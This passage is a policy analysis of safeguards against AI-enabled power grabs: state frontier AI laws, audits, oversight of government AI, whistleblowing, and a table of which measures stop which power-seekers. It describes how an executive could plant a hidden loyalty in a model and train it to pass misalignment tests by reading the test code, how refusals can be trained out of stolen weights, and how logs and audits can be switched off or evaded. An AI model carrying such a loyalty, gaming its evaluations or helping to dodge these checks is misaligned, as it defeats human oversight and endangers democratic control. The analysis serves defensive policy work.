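Some clauses are more relevant to power grabs. An Illinois developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties", which would cover an engineer who plants a loyalty in a model. Every three months, it must also normally send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and New York has a similar rule. These clauses are much weaker against a chief executive, who usually decides which changes to the weights are authorised.

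Illinois also went further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Auditors get unredacted documents, though the company may make them read the documents on its premises and restrict their notes. They check whether the company complies with the law and its own plan. The law firm Akerman compares the arrangement to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge it. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its plan even if the plan never mentioned power grabs.

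A legislator could close part of this gap by adding another kind of dangerous conduct to the law, such as helping anyone gain or keep public office unlawfully, with no minimum number of casualties. That clause would be hard to apply in a disputed election, and courts would probably not let a state enforce it against a federal agency. But it would still require companies to assess the risk from their own executives, and auditors to check that they had.

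The fines are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the Illinois maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Someone who expects to control the state will not care about any fine, but the lawyers, auditors and managers they need might care.

Illinois also gives some idea of how long legislation takes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill was filed in January 2025 and stalled that April for 13 months. Senators filed the first amendment on 11 May 2026, the Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the start of the audit duty at January 2028, three years after filing. The bill passed both chambers within 16 days of the first amendment, so anyone who wanted to add a clause about power grabs would have needed the wording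 ready beforehand.

Congress may still override much of this. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but an order is not a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president cannot cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is a more serious threat because it would bar states from putting new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the state laws. On 19 November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nobody had published the full new text by the end of the month.

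Industry wants one national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December panel where the head of a technology trade group argued that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI". A national rule would have another drawback as a safeguard against power grabs, because the president who enforced it might be the person it needed to restrain.

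People who work on statutes compare definitions, draft amendments, brief legislators' aides and find sponsors in both parties. After a law passes, they turn to the regulator. New York's new office can write rules "as needed" to carry out the act, so its staff will decide many details that legislators left open. Outsiders can send the staff proposals.

### Oversight of government AI

A legislative committee can call officials to testify, demand documents and cut a programme's budget. It can start within days, but it often doesn't know where to look until a journalist or an insider tells it, and officials who resist a subpoena can keep it in court for years. How actively it investigates also depends on which party holds the majority. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and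 government technology, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The committees had the same legal powers a year earlier. They are least likely to investigate a president when his own party runs them, which is also when he has the best chance of a self-coup.

Inspectors general work inside American agencies, with their own staff and access to files, and can open an investigation without a committee vote. They can publish findings and refer crimes to prosecutors, but they can't order an agency to stop. They also depend on the president for their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

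The heads of independent agencies have lost protection as well. For ninety years Congress could shield them from dismissal by the president, but the Supreme Court ended this in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) interprets the ruling as an attempt to make government easier to understand, since voters know whom to blame if the president controls an agency. But the ruling also lets a president remove a commissioner who refuses to go along with a power grab. Meanwhile the government has made some career officials easier to fire, and agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

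Courts can stop a programme within days by emergency order, if somebody with a legal stake sues and can show the judge how the system works. Caputo has three proposals for making this easier:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system behind an official action, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- A large enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would need a new public process.
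- Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, instead of deferring to their expertise.

Caputo's rule about model changes would help most against power grabs, because an update could introduce a secret loyalty. Suppose that three months before a vote, an election agency replaces the model that checks voter registrations. Today it might treat this as routine maintenance. Under the rule, opponents could demand the test results and challenge the switch in court. But federal law exempts military functions from much of the usual rule-making procedure, so extending the rule to an army's systems would require separate legislation.

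Procurement officers can act before a system exists. They can refuse to sign a contract without certain terms, and can later withhold payment or cancel it. Forethought recommends using these terms to make developers adopt the safeguards it proposes, and wants a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. It also wants technical staff in both the executive and the legislature, because a committee that has to rely on the executive's engineers cannot check what they tell it. Procurement rules have no effect when a government builds the system itself.

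Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, looked at what happens to oversight once systems are in use. They followed six government or police systems, from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, through ten stages from the first idea to the present. They found that similar features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ a lot.

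Several of the systems had formal safeguards that did little. Israel's military said analysts checked each target that its Lavender system suggested in Gaza, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each one, confirming only that the target was male. American police have to record a reason when they search Flock Safety's network of licence plate cameras, but many typed something too vague for anyone to audit the searches afterwards. Proposals to keep AI logs as public records therefore also need to specify what a useful entry contains.

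Surveillance laws can leave gaps. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a quicker way to pay on the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. Russia's law on biometric data exempts intelligence, security and police work. In the United States, private owners of Flock cameras share data informally with police, which gives federal agencies a way around state limits.

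Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud, is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. Tests found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often, and city officials cited data showing that it did worse than the existing process. Four of the other systems are still expanding, and Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, though this is uncertain. Sania and colleagues recommend that governments set performance limits before a pilot begins, so that officials can back out without losing face.

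That advice suits a welfare office better than a plot to seize power. Amsterdam's officials wanted a fair system and had no reason to hide the results, while a leader who wanted a loyal police system would welcome the failures an honest audit revealed. The study's six cases are useful as a catalogue of ways oversight can fail, but they can't show how often it works. The researchers needed systems with plenty of public information in English, and they left the features that restrain abuse for later work.

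People who work on oversight read contracts and audit logs, prepare questions for hearings and interview officials. They also help courts and legislatures hire staff who can understand the answers. A few human auditors can't read the records of thousands of AI agents without help. Longview Philanthropy would fund training for watchdogs such as inspectors general, and AI tools that help judges and legislators follow what defence and intelligence agencies do with AI.

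### Boards, outside evaluators and voluntary promises

A company's board can quickly dismiss a chief executive, but it may not be able to enforce the decision. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned in five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power throughout, but it lacked the support of staff and investors. Other boards lack even the legal power in practice. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

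Most large developers have also published frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will adopt. Each company sets its own triggers and decides whether it has met them. A company that breaks its framework faces only embarrassment, unless a law adds a penalty.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the change removes the pledge whenever the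 race is close, which is when keeping it would have hurt the company most.

State laws now give these frameworks some force. Under the Illinois act, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If staff who write company policy persuade the company to cover secret loyalties or misuse by executives in its published framework, the state could arguably enforce that promise, even though the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes such misuse. But a company may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could still have lawfully dropped its pledge if the Illinois act had already been in force.

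President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord has no legal force, and CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary pledge. It asks the companies to set up internal oversight teams, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the reports. These steps are sensible, but a company can stop taking them without penalty. At Meta, the committee would consist of directors whom the chief executive can replace. In CBS's description, the government accepts no limits on its own use of the technology.

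Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company over a long period, might learn more than an annual auditor. With enough access, they could test unreleased models and talk to the people who train them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to the idea. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

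An evaluator working on site at an AI company could notice that the chief executive's team had a separate version of the model, or that logging had stopped on one cluster of computers. What happens next depends on the terms of the evaluator's access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and can shut a plant down. But an AI evaluator who is there at the company's invitation may have to report the problem to the same executives who caused it. The most useful work here is negotiating an access agreement that sets out which systems evaluators may open, whom they may tell about problems, and who can remove them.

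### Sharing access and decisions

Forethought recommends that developers share their most advanced AI with several independent groups, so that no small circle has exclusive access. For example, the courts, the legislature's audit office and opposition parties might get a new model at the same time as the president's staff. If the president's lawyers used it to find a loophole for postponing an election, the opposition's lawyers could use it to look for the same loophole and prepare a challenge. Developers would also tell these groups how they are using their computing power and what their models can do, which would help outsiders notice a secret project.

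Wider access also helps criminals and foreign spies, especially with models that are good at hacking or weapons design. Developers can reduce the danger by letting outsiders use a model on the company's computers without giving them the weights. They could also share the ability to find software flaws before the ability to exploit them. But a company can cut off access to a model on its own computers at any time, so a contract or a law would have to guarantee that access.

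Forethought also advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development in one project unless other risks require it, and to build protections against coups into any plan to do so. Longview Philanthropy wants researchers to design public-private structures that keep control distributed. It also suggests spreading computing power among allied democracies.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers and affected communities should have a protected right to veto the transfer of AI research to military uses. A veto would need a trigger agreed in advance, such as a credible plan to use the work for surveillance of a minority. A group would vote on the transfer, the side seeking it could appeal a veto, and nobody could punish those who voted no. Universities could write the veto right into contracts, and funders could make grants conditional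 on it, without waiting for a treaty.

Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small mathematical model. Responsibility for preventing harm is divided equally among *n* people in a chain, and each extra person has a probability *α* of coordinating with the rest. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six people and *α* = 0.95, this is 0.774/6, or about 13%. The model assumes that the share is 100% with a veto. The calculation formalizes the familiar complaint that nobody performs a duty everyone shares, but it provides no evidence about real vetoes. Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile actors might capture the veto bodies, and they call for studies of real decisions.

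A determined leader could try to dismantle any of these arrangements before seizing power. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that a company has no authority to remove some safeguards, such as government oversight. Others become harder to remove once they work smoothly and people understand the reason for them. Forethought also suggests that some leaders only think of seizing power when they see a clear opportunity. That is plausible for a chief executive who drifts into a plot, but less so for a president who took office planning one.

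### Refusing, resigning and reporting

On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Soldiers broke in through the windows, but many moved slowly, and commanders did not carry out his order to drag lawmakers out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later. In its ruling, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

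The lawmakers had the legal power to stop Yoon, but they could use it only because the soldiers were slow. Robots following the same orders could have sealed the building in minutes. The sanction was also the quickest in this section and needed no investigation, lawsuit or budget.

Research on coups supports the idea that reluctant people matter. Singh counted coup attempts from the second half of the twentieth century and found that top commanders succeeded about two thirds of the time, mid-ranking officers about two fifths, and the lower ranks little more than a quarter. This fits his account of how coups work, since a general can make victory look settled more easily than a sergeant can. An AI system that could imitate the whole chain of command might give a junior plotter some of the general's advantage.

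Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) tested a common precaution, counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps armed forces such as a presidential guard or militarised police outside the army's command. Using data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, she found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this, but that counterbalancing did not reliably discourage attempts. Creating a new force can provoke a coup because the army resents the rival, and a coup that meets armed resistance can grow into a civil war.

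Counterbalancing works partly through human motives. Members of a presidential guard resist a coup because they expect to lose their jobs, or worse, if the army takes over. Plotters also struggle to win over officers they don't know in a separate organisation. Robots have no careers to protect and no old friends in the other service, but the separation between forces could survive automation if each force buys its systems from a different supplier and has its own commanders and keys.

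Employees of AI companies can refuse too. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the promise in February 2025. Letters work when a company can't easily replace the people who sign, so they put less pressure on an employer whose AI writes most of its code. Employees can also use a letter to support an ousted chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

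Resigning draws attention, but it takes the objector away from the systems and meetings they know about, whereas a whistleblower can stay. Illinois forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling a manager or the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. Officers and directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, except for any report that accuses them. This exception is the clause in the three state laws that most clearly addresses wrongdoing by a company's leaders.

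The act's main whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who finds that the chief executive has ordered a hidden loyalty may not qualify, and the loyalty may not count as a catastrophic risk. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations of the act, but ordering the loyalty would have to be a violation.

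Some lawyers advise employees before they report wrongdoing, and draft bills that would extend whistleblower protections to more staff and more kinds of wrongdoing. Others train people to recognise unlawful orders. For example, a military lawyer might take young officers through a case in which the president and the supreme court give opposite instructions, and ask each of them what they would do and whom they would call. This training costs little and can start immediately, but it will become less useful as AI systems take over officers' jobs, unless someone also decides what those systems should do in the same situation.

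## Which power-seekers each kind of measure can reach

A measure's reach is the set of power-seekers it can stop or delay, given who is able to remove it. For example, training officers to recognise an unlawful order does nothing about a chief executive who plants a hidden loyalty in a model. An audit could find that loyalty, but it would do nothing about a president who publicly demands obedient robots.

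The table below shows how seven measures would affect five kinds of power-seeker. It assumes that each measure is in place and works as its designers intended, so it overstates how effective most of them are. "Stops" means the power-seeker can't go on without the consent of people they don't control. "Delays" means the attempt takes more time or money, or is harder to hide. "Only if others enforce it" means the power-seeker can ignore or remove the measure unless somebody with independent power enforces it. "Does not reach" means the measure doesn't apply to the attempt, or the power-seeker gets past it almost at once. The company column describes a chief executive, and the foreign column describes someone who wants to use a stolen copy.

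| Measure | Head of an AI company | Elected head of government | Military commander | Foreign state or thief | Authoritarian ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and law-following training | delays | delays | stops | does not reach | delays |
| Logs with outside review | only if others enforce it | only if others enforce it | delays | delays | does not reach |
| Audits and tamper checks | delays | does not reach | delays | does not reach | does not reach |
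| Approval by several people | only if others enforce it | only if others enforce it | stops | stops | only if others enforce it |
| Laws, regulators and courts | stops | only if others enforce it | only if others enforce it | delays | delays |
| Several independent AI suppliers | delays | does not reach | delays | does not reach | does not reach |
| Staff who refuse or report | only if others enforce it | delays | delays | delays | delays |

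### The head of an AI company

A chief executive who wants to take over a country has access to the best AI but no army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson points out that company leaders get exclusive access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. Getting systems loyal to her into the armed forces is harder for the executive, because no army would knowingly buy robots that obey the head of the company supplying them. She therefore needs AI that hides its loyalty to her, passes every test and helps design weapons that share that loyalty.

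A power-seeker who wants a model to have a hidden goal first has to plant it. Davidson thinks the people best placed to do this are those who run the last stages of training, which give a model its personality and goals, because they could add another stage without reporting it. The team that tests models for misalignment would be useful allies, but the plotters don't need them if they can read the test code, since they can then train the model to pass. Keeping that code from the trainers is an easy precaution, though Davidson says he knows little about how the companies organise these teams.

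If an AI research assistant refuses to plant a loyalty, the executive has to find a version that will. She controls the model specification, so she can order one. She may not need to, because technical staff often retrain models during research, and Forethought warns that this could produce a model that breaks the original rules. She can also switch off the logs and appoint friendly approvers, unless outsiders hold copies of the logs and choose some of the approvers. Logs and approvals work much better against a head of research who plots alone, because that person has none of this authority.

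The number of people who would notice depends on how many still do the work. Suppose the job takes 20 engineers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people know, that chance rises to 86%. A report also has to reach an agency that will act on it.

An executive who trains a secretly loyal model must then keep the loyalty hidden. Davidson imagines someone inventing a better test five years later and running it on a stored copy. To prevent this, she has to lock away old weights and destroy training records, without knowing what her own staff or outside customers might check. He suspects that for much of a period of rapid AI progress, a careful plotter would conclude that she might get caught. Audits are valuable against a company head mainly because even one that finds nothing leaves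 her unsure about the next.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that fear of misalignment might also deter a power grab. An executive who can train a model to conceal one loyalty should worry that it conceals another, and a 5% chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI might put off someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was unconvinced, because a company that has decided to sell the model has already accepted that risk. But he conceded that a plotter would need to get her systems into the military faster than her competitors, and that fear of misalignment would make this less attractive.

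The last hurdle is getting the loyalty into the weapons. A general-purpose model probably won't steer every drone, so the loyalty has to survive in hundreds of specialised systems, and the contractors' engineers who review the designs must not notice it. Buying from several suppliers makes this harder. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. Neither contractors' reviews nor multiple suppliers stop a company that builds drones in its own factories.

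Laws get the strongest mark in this column because the government has police and the executive doesn't. She can't repeal a statute, and if the government learns of her plan early enough, it can arrest her and seize the computers. But today's frontier AI laws barely cover this conduct, and the balance of power may change. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies will gain political and economic power and lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own systems to sway the public. It cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. The danger is greatest just after a breakthrough. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that executives may then face "unprecedented temptation" to subvert their systems, and outside testers would also be furthest behind.

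### An elected head of government

A president can do most of this in public. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power often have a broad mandate from voters who are fed up with the system. The president needs AI that will obey him in the ministries, the police and above all the army. It doesn't have to be a brilliant strategist, because the strategy is obvious.

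Davidson told AXRP how a power grab might happen in the United States. As in Forethought's robot-army scenario, the president insists at a tense moment that military robots follow his orders, arguing that no drone has ever checked the law before obeying. Critics object, but he has a record of punishing people who cross him, and the contract goes through. He then ignores one check after another. When people protest, drones clear the square, probably without shooting many of them. He fires or jails officials who refuse to go along and replaces them with AI.

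Audits and tamper checks don't hinder any of this. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties would find one that the contract openly requires, and attestation would confirm that every robot was running the approved, obedient software. Using several suppliers doesn't protect against this either if they must all meet the same specification. It may even help him, since Davidson thinks a handful of competing companies could be in a weak position to refuse a government's demands.

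If a supplier's models refuse unlawful orders, the president can press the company to change the models, buy from a competitor or have the military build its own. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over usage limits was partly about this kind of pressure. Logs, approval rules and laws depend on inspectors he may be able to dismiss, approvers he may appoint, and courts whose orders his own staff must carry out. Congress can still choose to withhold money.

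Officials can slow down a power-seeking leader while they still hold their jobs. Once AI runs an office, opponents can't counter it just by using a better AI of their own. Davidson points out that theirs could analyse and recommend but would lack the legal authority to sign anything. The best time to act is therefore before the government buys the system.

Millions of people would notice a plot like this, but they might not agree that it was one, because many of his voters would say he was keeping a promise. A rule helps more if people can easily see that he has broken it. Forethought tentatively suggests one such rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only human troops could put down a rebellion. People could tell whether a robot had broken this rule without predicting how a court would rule, though there would still be hard cases, such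 as foreign fighters hiding in a crowd. Forethought wants testers to look for these cases in advance.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He assumed that two of the necessary steps were each about 40% likely, which multiplies to 16%, and then settled on a rough 10%. He also wondered whether to add the presidential and company routes together, which would raise the estimate. The estimate is too rough to show which route is more likely, and he saw considerations on both sides. It suggests, though, that a safeguard against only one route would leave much of the risk in place.

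### A military commander

A general has weapons but much less authority over their design. He usually can't rewrite the model specification, retrain the software or pick the supplier. He also answers to a civilian government. If he orders robots to surround the parliament and the government orders them back to barracks, a law-following robot faces one of the easier cases in constitutional law. Refusals work best against this kind of power-seeker, provided the robots still refuse when given an AI-drafted pretext.

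A power-seeker might also bypass the model's judgement by hacking it. Forethought worries that if one AI project designs most of an army's systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software everywhere, so that a few flaws expose most of the force. Buying from independent suppliers would make him find more flaws. Tamper checks can catch altered software before a base loads it, but they don't protect against a commander who gives orders to unaltered machines through the proper channel. Davidson told AXRP that the people who set up the software during procurement may be better placed to plant something in it than the officers who later command it.

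Forethought describes two ways to divide control of robots. They could operate as one large fleet, with several people having to approve each order, more people for bigger changes of plan, and perhaps a court able to veto. Alternatively, each junior officer could command a small group of robots, so that a general would still have to give orders through people.

Suppose an army has 1,000 robots in groups of 20, each under one officer. A general who wants the whole force has to win over all 50 officers. If a tenth of the force is enough because the rest stand aside, he needs only five officers. Fleet-wide approval is safer in this respect, as long as the approvers are outside his command, which is why it is marked "stops" in the table.

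Logs might reveal preparations for a coup, such as unusual transfers or repeated requests for codes, but nobody will read them in time once it starts. Courts martial can punish plotters only if the coup fails, because successful plotters appoint the judges. Few people would notice a coup before the first orders went out, but most of the officer corps would know within hours. Officers who refuse orders can slow a coup, as South Korea's soldiers did in 2024, but Singh found that coups led by top commanders usually succeed, so relying on refusal would be risky.

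### A foreign state or thief with a stolen model

A thief first needs access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes foreign states recruiting insiders and using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs to place false remote workers in technical jobs. Some of these workers run "laptop farms" to get into company systems. A US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. *AI Security Priorities* judges that the commercial background checks most technology companies use are not good enough against these methods.

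Approval rules are the best obstacle at this stage. If nobody can copy the weights without three colleagues' consent, one recruited employee isn't enough, and a hacker has to break the system that counts the approvals. Logs can reveal an unusually large transfer while it is still running, and colleagues may report someone who keeps asking for files they don't need. The threat of prison deters some recruits, but not the people abroad who recruit them.

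Once a stolen model is on someone else's computers, the developer's logs, approval rules and account bans no longer apply. Fingerprints don't help, since the stolen file is genuine. The thief can retrain it to stop refusing requests, possibly without anyone outside ever finding out. But the thief still needs computing power to run it. A criminal gang might run a few copies, while a government could run enough to staff a ministry or sell the service to a foreign general.

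A foreign state might prefer to tamper with the model instead of stealing it, for example so that a military drone passes its tests but fails to engage targets bearing the enemy's markings. *AI Integrity* considers states the most likely to do this, but argues that the fear of exposure restrains them, because it would damage diplomatic relations and risk retaliation. It ranks degrading a model's performance as easiest, planting a simple trigger as harder, and planting a sophisticated secret loyalty as hardest. Poisoning the data for early training requires no inside access, but tampering with later training does. Audits and separated duties are useful against tampering, though they do nothing about theft.

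### The ruler of an authoritarian state

Davidson considers countries such as China and Russia at very high risk of an executive coup, or something close to it, because their rulers are already at least halfway there. These rulers hold power but need AI to replace the police, officials and security officers who could still turn against them. Davidson told AXRP that he sometimes finds this problem "a bit hopeless".

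A ruler controls most of the measures that would restrain other power-seekers. His own ministries keep the logs, his courts interpret the law, and he chooses the suppliers. An audit for secret loyalties would help him make sure that the police software serves only him. Other senior figures may still have enough influence to insist on shared control of automated weapons, and Davidson hopes they will see the danger early. Ordinary officials can resist by working slowly until machines replace them. Many people would notice the ruler's power grab, but very few could safely oppose it.

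Much current repression doesn't need frontier AI. Sania and colleagues describe the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang that combines biometric, medical, location and communications data, mainly on Uyghurs. Officials can also enter religious activity, such as donating to a mosque. The system uses advanced computer vision to collect information, but investigators found that simple rules decided whom to detain. In Moscow, people who had joined past protests reported being arrested ahead of major holidays, before they had done anything. Refusals by the best American models would not have changed either system. The hard part was getting data from many agencies and police willing to act on it.

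More capable AI would still help such rulers, for example by reading everyone's private messages instead of searching for keywords, so the refusals might delay that kind of help. Governments could also withhold the best models or sell versions that won't help centralise power. Davidson discussed both ideas but worried that withholding is "just a delaying tactic", since China will develop its own powerful AI and sell access to other autocracies.

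Longview Philanthropy says it plans to focus on democracies because affecting authoritarian governments' use of AI "seems much less tractable", though it is open to proposals. It is right to hedge, since it offers no test of the claim. The claim is probably right for safeguards that have to operate inside the ruler's own government, since he can easily remove nearly all of them. It is weaker for chips, computing power and sales, which other countries control. Longview wants democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals in computing power, and it observes that authoritarian institutions can end when leaders age and die. If so, a five-year delay could matter a great deal where the ruler is 80. Low tractability also has to be weighed against the risk, which Davidson thinks is higher in authoritarian countries than in democracies.

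### When another model will do

A refusal only stops someone who has no other way to do the job. Suppose eight models can plan a purge of the civil service, and each independently refuses nine times in ten. The chance that at least one helps on the first try is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Real models' refusals aren't independent, so the actual figure would differ, but a plotter can also ask again.

Downloadable models make it easier to get around a developer's safeguards. Anyone with the weights can train the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, and researchers have repeatedly done this at low cost. The developer can't recall the file or see what people do with it. A government can also build its own system. The Israeli military developed Lavender in-house, as Sania and colleagues note, so no outside company's terms of use governed the finished system.

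An AI's refusal is a bigger obstacle when the task needs the very best model and only one or two developers have it. Finding flaws in an army's control systems before the army does might need such a model, while writing propaganda doesn't. Refusals also matter more when the AI runs inside a machine that the plotter can't reprogram. A rebel officer can't install his own software on a robot if its supplier and owner control what it runs. Davidson makes the same point about a president's opponents, who could not install their AI on robots the government controls. Training refusals into weapons and government AI agents can therefore block more power-seekers than training them into a chatbot, though not the person who decides what to install.

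Releasing weights has advantages too, since it widens access much as Forethought recommends, although Forethought would keep military capabilities among several overseers.

### Whether established safeguards cost more to remove

Forethought expects technical safeguards to become "increasingly costly" to remove once developers have established them and made them easy to work with. It also observes that laws are hard to pass and repeal, while company policies are easy to adopt and drop. 80,000 Hours is more pessimistic and thinks people in authority might remove whatever becomes inconvenient.

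Recent history suggests that a safeguard's age alone does very little to protect it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after about two and a half years, and Google dropped its promise on weapons after less than seven, but the Supreme Court also ended a protection for agency heads that had lasted ninety. But these are all cases in which somebody removed the safeguard, and nobody can count the times a leader considered removing one and decided against it.

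South Korea's parliament kept its power to end martial law because enough lawmakers got into the building and voted to end it. That fits Forethought's better argument, that removing some safeguards hurts other powerful people, who can resist. For instance, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But it can cancel the contract, so the terms offer protection only while the supplier has something the government can't get elsewhere.

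Established safeguards probably become riskier for company leaders to remove, but the case for presidents is much weaker. The risk is greatest for someone who needs secrecy. Suppose an AI company sends every log to an outside body, and the system doesn't slow researchers down. A chief executive who orders engineers to cut the connection has no innocent explanation, and the order itself becomes evidence. If the same system delays every experiment by a day, she can say she is speeding up research, and many of the staff will welcome the change. Engineers who make a safeguard less annoying therefore also make its removal more suspicious. A president who abolishes an oversight office openly and with popular support risks much less.

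### Measures that restrain one person and strengthen another

Laws aimed at AI companies usually give officials more power over them. If a statute let a ministry test unreleased models, read companies' logs and block any model it considered unsafe, a chief executive would find it much harder to hide a private version of a model. But a president who controlled the ministry would know what every company could do months before the opposition did. He could approve the most obedient model and block one that refused his orders by claiming it was unsafe.

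*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment research, identifies governments and the companies that train models as the two groups able to dictate AI behaviour at scale. It warns that authoritarian governments could legally compel developers to align models with official views. Better training methods would make models conform to those views more reliably.

Staff vetting can hinder some power-seekers but help others. *AI Security Priorities* recommends expanding security clearances, or something like them, at AI companies, which would help against remote workers hired under false identities. Clearances would also give officials influence over who works on the most powerful models. A government planning something illegitimate could withdraw them from the engineers most likely to object.

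Other measures shift power towards companies. A supplier that can remotely disable an army's robots may be able to stop a president's self-coup, but its chief executive can then threaten every later government. Forethought recommends simple, human-controlled off-switches on autonomous weapons, though much depends on who controls them. It also warns against training robots to do whatever a court says, because the court could then stage a coup. Today, soldiers would ignore judges who claimed the powers of the president and legislature. Forethought's tentative alternative is for the AI to predict what the judges would decide in good faith, which is safer but hard to define.

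A company can still get its way when officials and companies control AI jointly. In a fictional story from 80,000 Hours, the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. A company called Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict a collapse and he drops the idea, so Apex's executives get what they want without seizing the council.

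Forethought opposes centralising AI development partly because nobody outside a single project would have AI good enough to check the project's AI for secret loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed single project could still be safer than the present arrangement, in which little constrains the companies or the president. He thought several regulated projects would be safer than either.

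A sensible drafter of these measures would ask what the worst person likely to hold each new power would do with it. Forethought wants information about AI capabilities to reach independent expert bodies and legislators from every major party, as well as the executive. In the United States, the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so Congress could put model testers in its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, whose head, by statute, only Congress can remove. The office could publish the testers' findings but could not order anyone to stop.

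## How engineering and institutional measures depend on each other

Engineering and institutional measures are arguably complements, meaning that each is more useful when the other is strong. Technical safeguards need institutional support because a chief executive can order her engineers to remove them, and a president can buy models that never had them. A refusal trained into a model is more useful if a law or contract stops anyone from training it out, and the law or contract is more useful if the refusal works.

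Laws also need technical means of enforcement. Suppose a statute forbids a ministry from using AI agents to compile files on opposition politicians, and the ministry runs 10,000 agents that each take 20 actions an hour. If checking an action takes an inspector ten minutes, checking all 200,000 actions each hour would take more than 33,000 inspectors. About 33 inspectors could check a random sample of one action in a thousand. They would probably notice if the agents broke the law all day, but they would almost certainly miss a single illegal order. To enforce the statute, somebody has to build software that records every action in a log the ministry can't edit, and preferably also blocks forbidden actions before they happen.

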